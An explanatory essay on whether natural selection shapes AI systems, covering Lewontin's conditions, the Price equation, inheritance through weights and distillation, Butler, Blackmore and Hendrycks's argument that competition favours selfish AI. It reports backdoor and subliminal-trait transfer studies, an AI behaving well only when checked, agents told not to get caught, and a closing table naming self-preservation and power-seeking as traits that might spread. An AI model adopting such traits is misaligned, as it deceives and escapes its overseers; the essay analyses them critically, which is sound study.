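# Natural selection and the long-run evolution of AI systems

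## What natural selection requires

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that natural selection acts on artificial intelligence (AI) systems as it does on living things. On this view, the systems that leave the most copies and successors will determine what later systems are like, whatever their makers intended. They argue that we could therefore predict what AI will become if we knew what spreads. Critics reply that people design and choose these systems, so evolution in the wild is a poor guide to how AI will develop.

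Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because their bearers leave more copies or descendants. Charles Darwin described it in 1859 for plants and animals, and biologists have since defined it without reference to genes or life. The argument about AI concerns which traits spread through populations of systems over many generations. It is separate from the argument that any single AI with a goal would seek power because power helps with most goals.

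### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable.

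Requiring fitness to be heritable is too strict. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring for one generation, after which height makes no difference. Height is inherited but fitness is not, and the population still grows taller. Lewontin's later version, written in 1980 and reprinted in a 1985 book, requires only that variation be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls the conditions variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that they lead to selfish AI.

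Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he explicitly allowed for cultural inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

Fitness is the rate at which a variant propagates in its actual environment, regardless of its quality or worth. Lewontin describes experiments in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Ordinary RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, so the mutant was fitter only where the inhibitor was present. Similarly, a mediocre AI assistant that came with every new phone would be fitter than an excellent one that nobody could afford to run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for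 self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines an AI's fitness as the amount of computing resource that people allot to its descendants.

How quickly individuals reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A splits every day and type B every second day. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

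A replicator is anything that cells, people or machines copy, such as a gene, a computer file or a tune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* contrasts it with the interactor, the philosopher David Hull's term for something that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For a chatbot, the replicator would be the stored file, and the interactor would be the running assistant, which customers keep or abandon. But selection does not require replicators. Godfrey-Smith points out that parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals chosen at random from different generations. A new model that a company trains from scratch can meet that standard even if nothing in its file is copied from the old model's.

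Lewontin's principles apply whether the individuals are molecules, cells, organisms or whole populations, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell, but cells that contain only the mutant die. A trait could likewise spread among the AI models inside a company and ruin the company.

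### Who does the selecting

The three conditions don't require anyone to choose which individuals reproduce, but Darwin distinguished kinds of selection by the role that choice plays. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants, he called selection methodical when a breeder works towards a standard set in advance. French growers almost doubled the sugar yield of beet this way, testing the density of the roots and keeping the best for seed. Selection is unconscious when people preserve the animals they value and destroy the others without intending to alter the breed. For example, owners of pointers breed from their best dogs because they want good dogs, and over centuries this changes the breed. Natural selection, in Darwin's narrower use of the phrase, means that the individuals best fitted to their conditions generally survive and leave young. Darwin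 thought that there is a gradual transition from unconscious to methodical selection, and that natural selection also acts on farm animals, sometimes against their keepers' wishes.

AI has plausible counterparts to methodical, unconscious and blind selection. A laboratory that trains one model after another towards a target score selects methodically. Customers who drop one assistant for another select unconsciously, because they want help today and aren't thinking about the model the company will build next. If programs copied themselves from server to server and fast copiers outnumbered slow ones, the selection would be blind, meaning that no agent with foresight chooses what reproduces.

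The phrase "natural selection" has a broad sense, which includes selection by breeders and shoppers, and a narrow one, which excludes it. Godfrey-Smith takes the broad view, arguing that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. George Price, the population geneticist whose equation appears below, went further. In his posthumous essay *The Nature of Selection* (1995), he defines selection without reference to preferences or decisions, so the definition covers the rise and fall of firms and even Mussorgsky's choice of which pictures at an exhibition to set to music. In that sense, AI plainly undergoes selection. Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI with domesticated species in *The Selfish Machine*, agree but object that Lewontin's list is only a minimal definition, which very different processes can satisfy.

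### What one AI system inherits from another

Hendrycks lists several routes by which traits pass between AI systems, including direct copying, modification of an earlier version, training data, imitation and the reuse of successful designs. Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, are another route, and who or what does the copying varies from route to route.

| What passes on | How a later system gets it | Who or what copies |
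|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A developer starts from an existing model and adapts it | People choose the file; computers duplicate it almost without error |
| Code and design | A model that starts from scratch reuses an earlier architecture or training program | Engineers, including those of rival firms |
| Training data | A model learns from text that earlier models wrote | Developers who commission such text, or who gather it from the web without noticing |
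| Prompts | Users and companies reuse instructions that worked | People, and AI agents that write instructions for other agents |
| Imitated behaviour | A "student" model trains on the answers or actions of a "teacher" | The training algorithm, on examples that people supply |

The inheritance of weights has the clearest public record. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing them. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five came from fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and the others from quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as inheritance requires. But fine-tuned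 siblings resembled one another more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Developers were changing models quickly and in shared directions, for instance from many languages towards English only. The comparison used descriptive tags and documentation, so it is better evidence about declared features such as licence, language and task than about how the models behave.

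A model can inherit traits through its training data without anyone noticing. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to name the cat as its favourite animal. This effect is called *subliminal learning*. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also pick up traits related to the teacher's. It is still unclear how general the effect is. The LoRA paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, but concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, where the effect also appeared.

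This kind of copying loses a lot, and some traits more than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse requests almost every time a hidden trigger was present. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' output probabilities inherited substantially more. Behaviour that shows up on standard benchmarks transferred even through number sequences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a trait through ten generations of models, each a student of the last. The trait's internal trace dropped sharply at the first step and slowly afterwards. Extending the trend to generation thirty leaves about half of the teacher's level, but that is far beyond the data.

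A model can also pass on some of its working habits to another model trained on its output. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on records of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The agent inherited every type of action Claude used, but even its successful runs shared only about a fifth of Claude's tool signatures.

AI still meets Lewontin's conditions despite this loss, because inheritance only requires offspring to resemble their parents more than chance would predict. But the loss affects how far and in which direction a population moves, and calculating that requires an equation.

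### The Price equation

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave a formula that separates the effect of selection on a population from other causes of change. In his example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, those who pass will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, even though nobody's IQ has changed. If the course also changes students' IQs, the formula needs a second term for that change.

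The derivation takes a few lines; this one follows Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Let the population contain several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of it, has a trait of value zᵢ and propagates at rate wᵢ. The average trait is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ and the average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ. One generation later, the share of the population that descends from type i is

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

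Descendants may differ from their ancestors, so let the average trait among the descendants of type i be zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The change in the population's average is then

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

Putting in the expression for qᵢ′ gives the usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait propagate faster, negative when they propagate more slowly, and zero when the two are unrelated.

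E stands for an average over the population, and E(wΔz), the transmission term, is the average change between parent and successor, weighted by the parent's fitness. Frank points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) that a parent that reproduces little adds little to this average. In biology the term covers mutation, among other things. In AI it would cover whatever developers do to a model between versions, along with the losses from distillation.

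Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, drops out as a special case. Take fitness itself as the trait, so that zᵢ = wᵢ, and suppose that successors inherit it perfectly, so that Δzᵢ = 0. The transmission term vanishes. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and so

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

A variance cannot be negative. With perfect inheritance, average fitness therefore never falls, and it rises for as long as variants differ.

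Without perfect inheritance, average fitness can fall despite selection. Price (1972) argued that readers had misunderstood Fisher, whose theorem concerned only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes. Harris gives an extreme example for AI, a chain in which each program designs a single successor. With only one variant at a time, selection causes no change, and if every program designs a worse successor, fitness falls towards zero.

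The equation is an identity, true of any two populations that can be linked by descent. The biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield have dismissed it as a tautology that leaves people wrongly thinking they have built a model. Frank, who called it a tautology before they did, defends it as a tool for separating causes. He also accepts that the equation alone cannot track a population through several rounds of selection. A forecast also requires the fitnesses and the rules of transmission, updated as conditions change.

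### Selection against correction

In the following invented example, the two terms work in opposite directions. Half of a population of AI assistants has an engagement-seeking trait that makes them try to prolong conversations. Assistants with the trait propagate at a rate of 1.2, perhaps because the companies that deploy them value high usage, and the others propagate at 0.8. The trait has a value of 1 where present and 0 where absent, so its average is its share of the population.

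With perfect inheritance, average fitness is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. Average fitness rises by 0.04, which equals the variance of fitness, as Fisher's theorem requires. The ratio of bearers to others grows by half each generation, so the trait reaches 98% after ten generations.

If developers remove the trait from 10% of the bearers' successors, the selection term is still +0.10, but the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06. The share therefore rises only to 54%.

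For the long run, call the share p and the correction rate r. The next generation's share is

p′ = 1.2(1 − r)p / (0.8 + 0.4p)

The share stops moving when p′ = p. Dividing both sides by p leaves 0.8 + 0.4p = 1.2(1 − r), and hence

p = 1 − 3r

When the correction rate r is 10%, the trait settles at 70%. If r is a third or more, the formula gives zero or less, so the trait dies out.

| Successors corrected | Share after one generation | Long-run share |
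|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 54% | 70% |
| 20% | 48% | 40% |
| One third | 40% | 0% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Here, developers must correct at least 1 − 0.8/1.2, or one third, of successors. If bearers propagated ten times as fast as the others, developers would need to correct 90%. Developers could also reduce the selection term by deploying bearers less readily. If the bearers' rate fell from 1.2 to below 0.8, the trait would decline without any retraining.

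The assumption here that no assistant newly acquires the trait is generous to the developers. If 5% of the other assistants' successors pick it up, for example because rival firms copy a feature that seems to work, then correcting a third of the successors of assistants that have the trait no longer eliminates it. The trait instead settles at about 27%.

At the 70% resting point, the population still meets all three of Lewontin's conditions: assistants vary, successors mostly resemble their parents, and assistants with the trait propagate faster. Yet the population doesn't change from one generation to the next. Godfrey-Smith reports a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a strongly heritable trait is associated with higher fitness, but a steady downward bias in inheritance exactly cancels the effect.

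The three conditions do not determine the rates of 1.2 and 0.8 either. If the rates were swapped because customers tired of assistants that would not let them go, the trait's share would fall from 50% to 40% in the first generation. If the trait were instead "admits when it does not know", with the original rates, the same algebra would describe the spread of honesty. When the conditions are met, something will be selected, but what is selected depends on who is choosing or copying, what they reward, and how much they alter between versions. People have to find that out by observation.

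Someone who accurately measures which traits spread can still be wrong about why they spread. Price gave the example of a prospector who picks out rocks by their visible gold and, where silver occurs alongside gold, brings home more silver without looking for it. Godfrey-Smith would say that the silver was not selected, because it played no part in the choice. An engagement-seeking trait might spread in the same way, because it occurs alongside the fluency that customers pay for. Developers who could separate the two could remove the engagement-seeking trait without losing sales.

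## The view that technology evolves like living things

Darwin counted breeders and even ordinary dog owners as selectors of the animals they keep. A bolder view, almost as old as Darwin's theory, is that selection acts on technology itself and that people are part of how it reproduces.

### Samuel Butler's machines

The English writer Samuel Butler was living in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He traced all machinery back to the lever and proposed that someone sort machines into genera and species, as naturalists sort animals. Watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thought they might one day drive clocks to extinction. Some machines also had "rudimentary organs", parts that no longer did anything but showed what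 the machine descended from. In his account, usefulness to people played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and he recommended destroying every machine immediately.

Butler expanded on the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that destroyed its machines after being persuaded by a treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, which he translates. The treatise's fictional author fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. A later chapter, *The Machines*, gives an example of a rudimentary organ. The small knob under the bowl of tobacco pipes of the time was a remnant of a broad, flat one on early pipes, which let a smoker rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it.

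In *The Machines*, Butler's fictional author argues that machines could have a reproductive system even though people make them. Red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, so the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and people could be part of the machines' in the same way. The machine that makes thimbles is not itself a thimble, but a butterfly does not produce butterflies directly either; it lays eggs, which become caterpillars. A steam engine is less like a single animal than like a city, because each of its parts has its own breeders.

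The clover comparison shows that a thing can depend on another species to reproduce and still evolve. But engineers have more control over engines than bees have over clover. A bee moves pollen but has no access to the clover's genes, whereas engineers keep an engine's drawings and alter them before building the next one.

The treatise has a better argument in reply to a different objection, that machines must always remain servants because any machine that stops serving people will die out. According to the treatise, animals improve because they compete, and people do the competing for machines, which cannot do it themselves. Anyone who neglects to adopt better machines falls behind those who do. The machines need no will of their own for this to happen. If one mill owner buys faster looms, the others must follow or close, so looms will get faster even if every owner would have preferred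 to keep the old ones. People could not simply give up machines either, since the treatise estimates that humanity would die out in six weeks without any machines or the knowledge to make them.

*Erewhon* also contains a reply to the treatise. Its author regards machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so that a spade is a longer forearm. On this view, machines evolve as parts of us, and there is no rival race to fear. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler wrote that this view eventually led to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), so he took it at least as seriously as the treatise's. In an earlier preface, he regretted that some reviewers had read the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin.

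### Universal Darwinism and memes

Butler argued by analogy, but the biologist Richard Dawkins gave a reason in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to think that no analogy was needed. *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) explains Dawkins's "universal Darwinism" as the principle that information will evolve wherever something copies it with variation and selection. Genes are one instance. Dawkins proposed that culture contains another, which he named the *meme*. A meme is whatever people copy when they imitate each other, such as a tune, a catchphrase, a clothing fashion or a way of making pots.

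The philosopher Daniel Dennett called natural selection an algorithm, meaning a procedure that gives the same result whatever carries it out. Long division, for example, gives the same answer in ink or in chalk. Dennett described Darwin's idea as "a scheme for creating Design out of Chaos without the aid of Mind". If he is right, natural selection works the same way whether the copies are made of DNA, spoken words or computer files.

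The psychologist Susan Blackmore, a leading proponent of applying the idea of memes to technology, argues in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010) that given copying, variation and selection, design "must" appear. This claim is too strong, because the Price equation shows that a steady bias in copying can cancel the effect of selection. The evolutionary algorithm can work in any material, but only if copying is accurate enough.

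Memes matter to the argument about technology because they can spread even if they are not good for people. Blackmore cites chain letters and email viruses, which consist of an instruction to pass the message on, plus threats and promises to make people comply. Many memes spread because they are useful or enjoyable, but these do not need to be either.

The European witch trials, in which courts executed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people, are a grimmer case. Historians have long wondered who gained from them. Blackmore reports a study of the trials around the German city of Trier, in which Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry found that the trials were slow and expensive, the persecutors did not profit, and everyone involved suffered. They concluded that beliefs about witches had changed over time in ways that helped the beliefs spread at the expense of the people who held them. Boudry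 later co-wrote *The Selfish Machine*, which argues that AI is more like a domestic animal. It is therefore possible to accept that some ideas spread for no one's benefit and still doubt that AI will do the same.

Many researchers who study culture reject the idea of memes. The biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, for instance, accept that culture evolves but deny that it consists of replicators.

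### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore's argument begins with the bodies that genes build, which Dawkins called "vehicles" because they carry and protect genes. One kind of vehicle, the human being, became good at imitation and so became the copying machinery for memes. Memes led people to make books, telephones and computers. If these products start to copy, vary and select information by themselves, the same step will have happened again, and there will be a third replicator. Blackmore first called it the *teme*, short for "technological meme", and later renamed it the *treme* because the first name had caused confusion.

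Machines are gradually taking over the copying, selection and variation of memes from people. The invention of writing about five thousand years ago made memes last longer, but people still copied them by hand and chose what to copy. With printing, machines took over the copying, and digital storage later made the copies more accurate. Search engines then began to do some of the choosing, and programs that assemble new essays from old ones began to supply variation.

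Blackmore had wondered for years whether digital information was different from other memes. In *Temes* (2010), she answers that it is different when machines copy, vary and select it, and she calls such information a teme. A song on the internet is still a meme if a person wrote it and other people chose to share it. In 2010 she guessed that the amount of teme material was tiny but growing. Her candidates were search engines, some spam filters, free-roaming bots, and worms and viruses that their creators had abandoned.

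Search engines are a weak candidate for technology that evolves like living things. They choose which pages people see, but people write most of the new pages. Evolution requires copying, variation and selection to act on the same line of descent, and Blackmore concedes that these processes are not yet bound together in technology as they are in an organism; a book, for example, needs a separate printing press to copy it.

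Language models come closer to meeting Blackmore's definition of a teme. They generate variants of existing text, other programs filter the results, and later models learn from what is left. She counts AI, and systems that communicate with each other without human intervention, as signs that this third replicator is slipping out of control. But people at companies still decide what to train on and which models to keep. As long as they do, AI models meet only part of her definition and remain largely memes.

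She argues that technology improves as a replicator because copying the instructions for making something works better than copying the thing itself. If Frances learns to make fig pudding by watching Frederick, she will probably repeat his mistakes, but she need not if he gives her the recipe. Genes have worked by instructions for billions of years, while culture is only now beginning to, with production lines and music files. A chatbot fits the pattern well, since whatever happens to one running copy doesn't change the stored weights, and the next copy starts from the same file.

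Blackmore compares a new replicator's effect on humans to that of a parasite, which may kill its host or settle into a partnership with it. She thinks that memes drove the growth of the human brain, because bigger brains were better at imitating, and that this could have killed us off, because big brains use a great deal of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Temes would make similar demands on the energy and other resources of the whole planet. She also cites evidence that diseases passed between unrelated contemporaries are more harmful than diseases passed from parent to child. Early memes probably travelled mostly within families, whereas digital information travels mostly between peers, so by this reasoning it could be more dangerous.

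Blackmore lists six possible outcomes. Temes might ruin the planet and destroy all life, including themselves, or kill off people but leave other living things. They might also become able to repair and copy their own machines, and then outlast everything else. In the milder cases, people and temes coexist, or merge through implants and other artificial parts. Finally, a fourth replicator might emerge from the third. She rightly calls much of this speculation, since a list that ranges from extinction to stable partnership rules out very little.

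Blackmore is more definite about the direction. *The Next Replicator* (2015) suggests that people may go the way of the mitochondrion, once a free-living cell, which a larger cell absorbed and which now supplies it with energy. People would do the same for the machines by running the power stations. She doesn't expect anyone to prevent this, because we want what the machines give us too much. Butler's mill owner illustrates the same point, which depends less than the rest of her argument on whether memes are replicators. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), by a former meme enthusiast, dismisses the whole idea of a third replicator as hand-waving, but a critic who agrees could still accept that people will give up independence for convenience.

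### Dyson, Basalla and Kelly

The historian George Dyson took Butler's title for a book, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), and added a claim about what is evolving. According to the philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, the book argues that all intelligence is collective, as a mind emerges from neurons that are not intelligent themselves, and that a global intelligence is now emerging from the links among people and machines. Salon (1997) inferred that AI might arise "undirected and unplanned" instead of coming out of a laboratory. Dyson writes in the introduction, as quoted in Third Bit's *Global Intelligence* (2008), "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". This is weak evidence that technology evolves like living things, because a network can grow without a plan and still contain nothing that reproduces with inherited differences.

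The historian George Basalla made a more cautious case in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that every new artefact is based on some earlier one. Barbed wire, for example, imitated the thorny Osage orange hedges that American farmers had planted to keep cattle in. Inventors produce far more novelties than a society can use, and people select among them for economic, military and cultural reasons. Basalla did not claim that technology has interests of its own, and he rejected the idea that its evolution amounts to overall progress.

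Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, went much further in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He treats all technology as one self-reinforcing system, the "technium", which extends the evolution of life. He uses "wants" to mean tendencies, such as a tendency towards greater complexity, rather than conscious wishes. One of his main arguments is that several people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time, which suggests that an invention becomes hard to avoid once its predecessors exist. Such cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but inventors with the same tools and problems would be expected to reach the same answers whether or not technology as a whole has a direction.

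Natural selection does not aim at greater complexity or intelligence. Boudry and Friederich object that many early predictions about evolving machines, and some recent ones, treated evolution as a ladder, with machines as the next step up. Butler's letter deserves the criticism, since it presents machines as our successors in supremacy, superior even in self-control, and treats their victory as a question of time. *Erewhon* is more careful in places. Its treatise describes oysters and machines alike as adapted only to the emergencies they are likely to face. Blackmore denies that the process has a goal, and expects only that better copiers will replace worse ones. The criticism applies better to Kelly, who argues openly that the process has a direction.

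Without the assumption that evolution progresses toward greater intelligence, a forecast that machines will become more intelligent has to rest on what people reward. In the current market, AI companies compete to make their models more capable, and customers pay for that capability. If customers mainly wanted low prices, evolution might just as well produce simpler machines.

### Descent, fit and self-propagation

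These writers tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that technology changes by descent, with new technologies arising as modified versions of old ones. The second is that selection explains why technologies fit their uses. The third and boldest is that technology serves its own spread, and benefits people only to the extent that doing so helps it spread.

Descent is the easiest to establish. The watch, barbed wire and the family trees of AI models that Laufer and colleagues reconstructed all show it. But descent does not imply selection. The knob on Butler's tobacco pipe clearly had an ancestor, but the character who explains it says that "use and disuse" had reduced it, and nobody in the story suggests that pipes with smaller knobs sold better.

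It is harder to tell whether selection explains why technologies suit their purposes, because a well-designed object looks the same however it came about. For example, an engineer might have worked out how to build a good governor, the device that kept a steam engine's speed steady, or workshops might have tried many and kept those that worked. To find out, a historian would need to know how many variants people tried, how many failed, and how well the makers could predict the results. Most inventions probably involve both planning and trial and error, and critics of technological evolution argue mainly about the proportions.

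The claim about self-propagation needs an example of a technology that spreads even though its users don't want it. Suppose two browser toolbars come bundled with free programs, and each reaches 1,000 new computers a month. Each month users remove half the copies of the first, but only 5% of the copies of the second, because it reinstalls itself. The number of copies levels off when monthly removals equal the 1,000 new copies, at 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 for the first toolbar and 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 for the second. The second toolbar becomes ten times as common even though users don't like it any better than the first.

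This still doesn't show that the toolbar serves its own propagation, because a company presumably earns money from it, and its spread serves that company much as the spread of sugar beet serves growers. Suppose the company goes bankrupt and the bundling stops, but every ten installed copies put one new copy a month on other computers. The first toolbar then gains 10% and loses 50% a month, and soon disappears. The second gains 10% and loses 5%, so its numbers grow by about 80% a year, even though it now benefits no one. Its behaviour is selfish in the evolutionary sense, since it spreads its own information at others' expense, although it doesn't want or intend anything. Blackmore's abandoned worms and viruses are real programs of this kind.

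So technology can serve its own propagation, but the toolbar is hard to remove because its programmers made it that way, not because it evolved to be. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without mutation, which makes them a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. If a security company found a way to remove a further 20% of the toolbar's copies each month, their number would fall by 15% a month, and no altered copy would appear that could avoid removal. A program whose copies differed slightly and passed on their differences might produce a copy that could.

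## The view that competition will select selfish AI

A toolbar that evolved ways around removal would have to copy itself. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AI could become selfish without copying itself, because companies and armies that compete with one another would do the copying. His 2023 paper draws a conclusion from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
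2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. Therefore, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The conclusion is about the most influential systems, so one careful laboratory can't prevent the outcome. If that laboratory builds an AI that puts people first, and others build less scrupulous ones that win more customers, the careful laboratory's success changes little. Hendrycks also describes a better scenario, which he thinks is highly improbable. In it, a single trustworthy company discovers how to make human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, so nobody else has much reason to build their own and selection has almost nothing to act on.

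Other writers fear a single AI with a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks replies that an AI with such a narrow goal would do badly among many other AIs, because its rivals would use their resources better.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If selection only *may* dominate, then the most influential AIs only *may* be selfish. Someone who gave the first premise a 50% chance, and the second an 80% chance if the first is true, would get 40% from this argument, which is too low for "probably". Hendrycks's lecture slides on the argument have the same gap, since the premise is that selection "may be" a dominant force but the headline claim is that it "will dominate".

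### Variation, inheritance and fitness in AI

The first premise requires AI to meet Lewontin's three conditions. One is variation, and Hendrycks expects many AIs rather than one, since armies, companies and private users will adapt models to their different goals. Variety also improves decisions. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. People might supply some of that variety at first, but he doubts that this would last, because they would add little to the decisions of AIs far more capable than they are.

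For inheritance, Hendrycks requires only that each generation of AI resemble the one before, as even models trained from scratch do. Change can be rapid as long as adjacent versions are alike. In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, he sets the standard at "non-zero similarity" and calls it very easy to meet.

A standard this low is little help in predicting which traits will last. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Hendrycks gives a stricter one from Godfrey-Smith, which requires variation to persist "without developmental bias", meaning that offspring do not consistently differ from their parents in one direction. Developers create this kind of bias when they find a fault in one model and train it out of the next. AI therefore does not clearly meet the stricter standard for any trait that developers are good at removing.

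AI meets the third condition, since people copy and imitate some models far more than others. Hendrycks accepts that the remaining question is how strong selection will be. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, there are many different ones, and their owners compete hard.

His main example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple, static pages. Later ones, such as Google Chrome, added video, tabs, pop-up blockers and extensions, and users switched to them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was protected because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. But it became slow and insecure, and more and more websites did not work properly in it, so people stopped using it. Microsoft released the final version in 2022 and moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying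 technology as Chrome. Hendrycks concludes that Chrome was so good at propagating its information that even its bitterest rivals now imitate it.

Browsers show variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, all within a few decades, but they are poor evidence for the second premise. Chrome spread because people preferred it. Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems that are hard to remove, yet Internet Explorer was hard to remove and still died out.

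### How the market would do the selecting

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a May 2023 essay for *TIME*, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive with an AI assistant. At first the assistant drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does this better than the employees, so the executive gives it control of the inbox and then access to the company's bank accounts. Months pass without an error, and the executive checks its work less often. Companies that restrict their AIs fall behind, so the executive hands over open-ended tasks such as designing the next product. Eventually AIs run the economy and the executive has only a title.

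In this scenario, nobody wants to lose control, but companies have to keep up with their rivals, as Butler's mill owners did. Checks are easy to cut because they look like a waste after months without finding a problem. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An AI that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one, and an AI that misbehaved only when nobody was checking would have a perfect record.

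The story explains why AIs would gain power, but not why the powerful ones would be selfish. Hendrycks attributes the selfishness to differences in the rules that companies give their AIs. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options. It may seldom use them, but it will outperform the first when breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect.

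In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument lacked a formal model. Even a very small model shows what this step depends on. Suppose two agents each earn their owners $100 a month legally. Once every ten months, on average, each gets an illegal opportunity worth $50, with a 10% chance of a $200 fine. The first agent never takes it. The second takes it whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine, which is $20 here. It therefore makes an extra $30 every ten months, for an average of $103 a month. If companies copy agents each month in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of the second type to the first grows by 3% a month. Starting from equal numbers, the second type is twice as common after two years and 19 times as common after 100 months.

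If the chance of a fine rises to 30%, the expected fine is $60, so the second agent obeys the law and the two earn the same. The second agent never does worse than the first in this model, because it can always behave as the first would.

The model leaves out how other people react to the agents. If customers could tell the agents apart and paid 5% more for one that would never cheat them, the first agent would earn $105 and spread faster than the second. Having more options can hurt an agent when others fear how it will use them. Hendrycks's step therefore holds only if customers cannot tell which rules an agent follows, or don't care enough to pay more for stricter ones.

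He also expects selection to work quickly, because AIs could eventually revise their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and selection depends on the number of generations rather than years. This is only partly right, because short generations speed up selection only if the differences between variants also show up quickly, as they might if AIs competed in trading or computer security. In the example above, frequent revision would not help the dishonest agent to spread, because opportunities to cheat would arise no faster.

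*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a better example than the browser. Streaming services and social media companies keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the rest, which the paper calls "survival of the most addictive". Customers can thus select a trait that harms them even when nobody is breaking the law, because they choose what to watch next without choosing the habits they will have in a year.

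Hendrycks's evidence that competition already erodes safety comes partly from the history of AI companies. In the 2025 textbook, Hendrycks writes that safety-minded researchers copy the habits of less cautious rivals because they expect to fall behind otherwise, but concedes that this is "not based on actual selection events", since no company has to fail first. People who act on a forecast are planning, and if they can foresee losing customers, they can also foresee losing control of their AI. Whether they act to prevent that loss of control depends on who would be harmed by it, and when.

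### The traits that would spread

Eyes evolved independently in many branches of life because seeing is useful almost everywhere. Biologists call this *convergent evolution*. Hendrycks suggests that AIs from different makers could converge on certain traits in the same way.

| Trait | Why it would spread |
|---|---|
| Being useful | People adopt products that help them |
| Appearing useful | People can reward only the help they believe they are getting |
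| Preserving itself | Owners more often switch off AIs that are easy to switch off |
| Seeking power | An AI with more resources and influence achieves more for its owner and can press people to keep using it |

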